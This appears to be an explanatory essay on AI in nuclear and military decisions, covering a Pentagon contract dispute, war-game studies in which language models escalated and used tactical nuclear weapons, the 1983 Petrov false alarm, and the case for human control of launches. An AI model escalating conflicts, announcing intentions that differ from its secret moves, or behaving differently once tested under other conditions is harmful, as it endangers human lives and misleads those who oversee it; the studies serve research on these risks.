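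In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, which would prevent suppliers from imposing their own limits. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the conflict that followed with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Without limits from suppliers, safety depends more on the department's own rules and how strictly it applies them.

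### War games with language models

There is almost no data from real crises on how AI advisers would behave, so researchers have run simulations. In Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), eight copies of a language model each governed a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers didn't tell the models that the world was simulated. They tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

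They scored every action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score per country rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions, which averaged roughly one nuclear action per neutral game. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7% of its actions.

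Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer and more demanding game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

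GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and won none of those against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%.

Payne also built in accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of being more severe than the model had chosen. The opponent couldn't tell that the escalation was unintended. At 10% per action, ten actions have a 65% chance of producing at least one accident. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices.

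#### Whether simulated choices predict real ones

These results may reflect the rules of the games more than how models would behave in real crises. In Payne's simulation, the side that escalates further generally gains territory, enough territory wins the game, and no player is held responsible for the deaths. A model that escalates may simply be playing to win, like a chess player who sacrifices a queen.

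Both studies have other limits. Rivera and colleagues call theirs a proof of concept and warn that different prompts could change the results. They had no human players for comparison, though they cite earlier research in which people acted more cautiously in similar games. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other details. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced.

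The rates of nuclear use therefore poorly predict what an AI adviser would recommend to a president. GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is more useful evidence because it concerns how far a test result carries over to another setting. An evaluator who had seen only the games without deadlines would have judged the model restrained, perhaps too restrained, but a real nuclear crisis would almost certainly involve a deadline.

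Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The more immediate concern is the advice that models give leaders. Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders who come to rely on this advice may follow it with little thought, which would effectively leave the decisions to the model.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, so Soviet leaders would have had less than that to decide on a response.

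Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew the satellite system was new and not fully reliable. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

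Petrov later said he had been far from certain. He also had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radars too, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war. But the minutes he had were valuable because they let him compare the warning with other evidence, which a system that responded automatically to the satellites would not have done.

Doubt is especially important because real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a warning system detects every attack but also raises one serious false alarm every ten years. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Even if engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, about 90% of the alarms would still be false.

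### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

All three criteria support the view of Stix and colleagues that people should reject direct AI control of nuclear weapons whatever its benefits. The harm could be close to the worst possible, one launch can provoke another, and nobody can recall a missile. Testing can't provide much reassurance, because engineers have many false alarms to learn from but no example of a real nuclear attack on a nuclear power. An enemy planning such an attack would also try to make it look unlike anything in the training data.

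The main argument for automation is deterrence. A country might fear that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, and an automatic system could guarantee retaliation. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because the systems reduce human control. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation, although by most accounts it left the final launch to officers in a bunker.

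A guarantee of retaliation deters an attack only if the other side knows about it, and the retaliation would follow a false alarm as reliably as a real attack. Submarines offer much of the same protection without that risk. They are hard to destroy in a first strike, so a country can wait until it is sure that it has been attacked and still retaliate.

In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then. A 2023 bill in the US Congress would have made human oversight of nuclear launches a legal requirement, but it didn't pass (cited in Rivera et al.).

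These promises are hard to verify because no country lets its rivals inspect its launch software. Their wording also matters, because a promise that covers only the final decision would allow AI to prepare all the information behind it. The 2022 commitment also covers "informing" the decision.

AI could still make nuclear warning safer if it helped people doubt an alarm. In 1983 it might have pointed out that the sun, the clouds and the satellite were lined up in a way that could produce false flashes. But it could also take away the comparison Petrov relied on, between satellites that reported missiles and radars that didn't. If one model merged both sources into a single message, such as "92% chance of attack", the officer on duty would no longer know that they disagreed.
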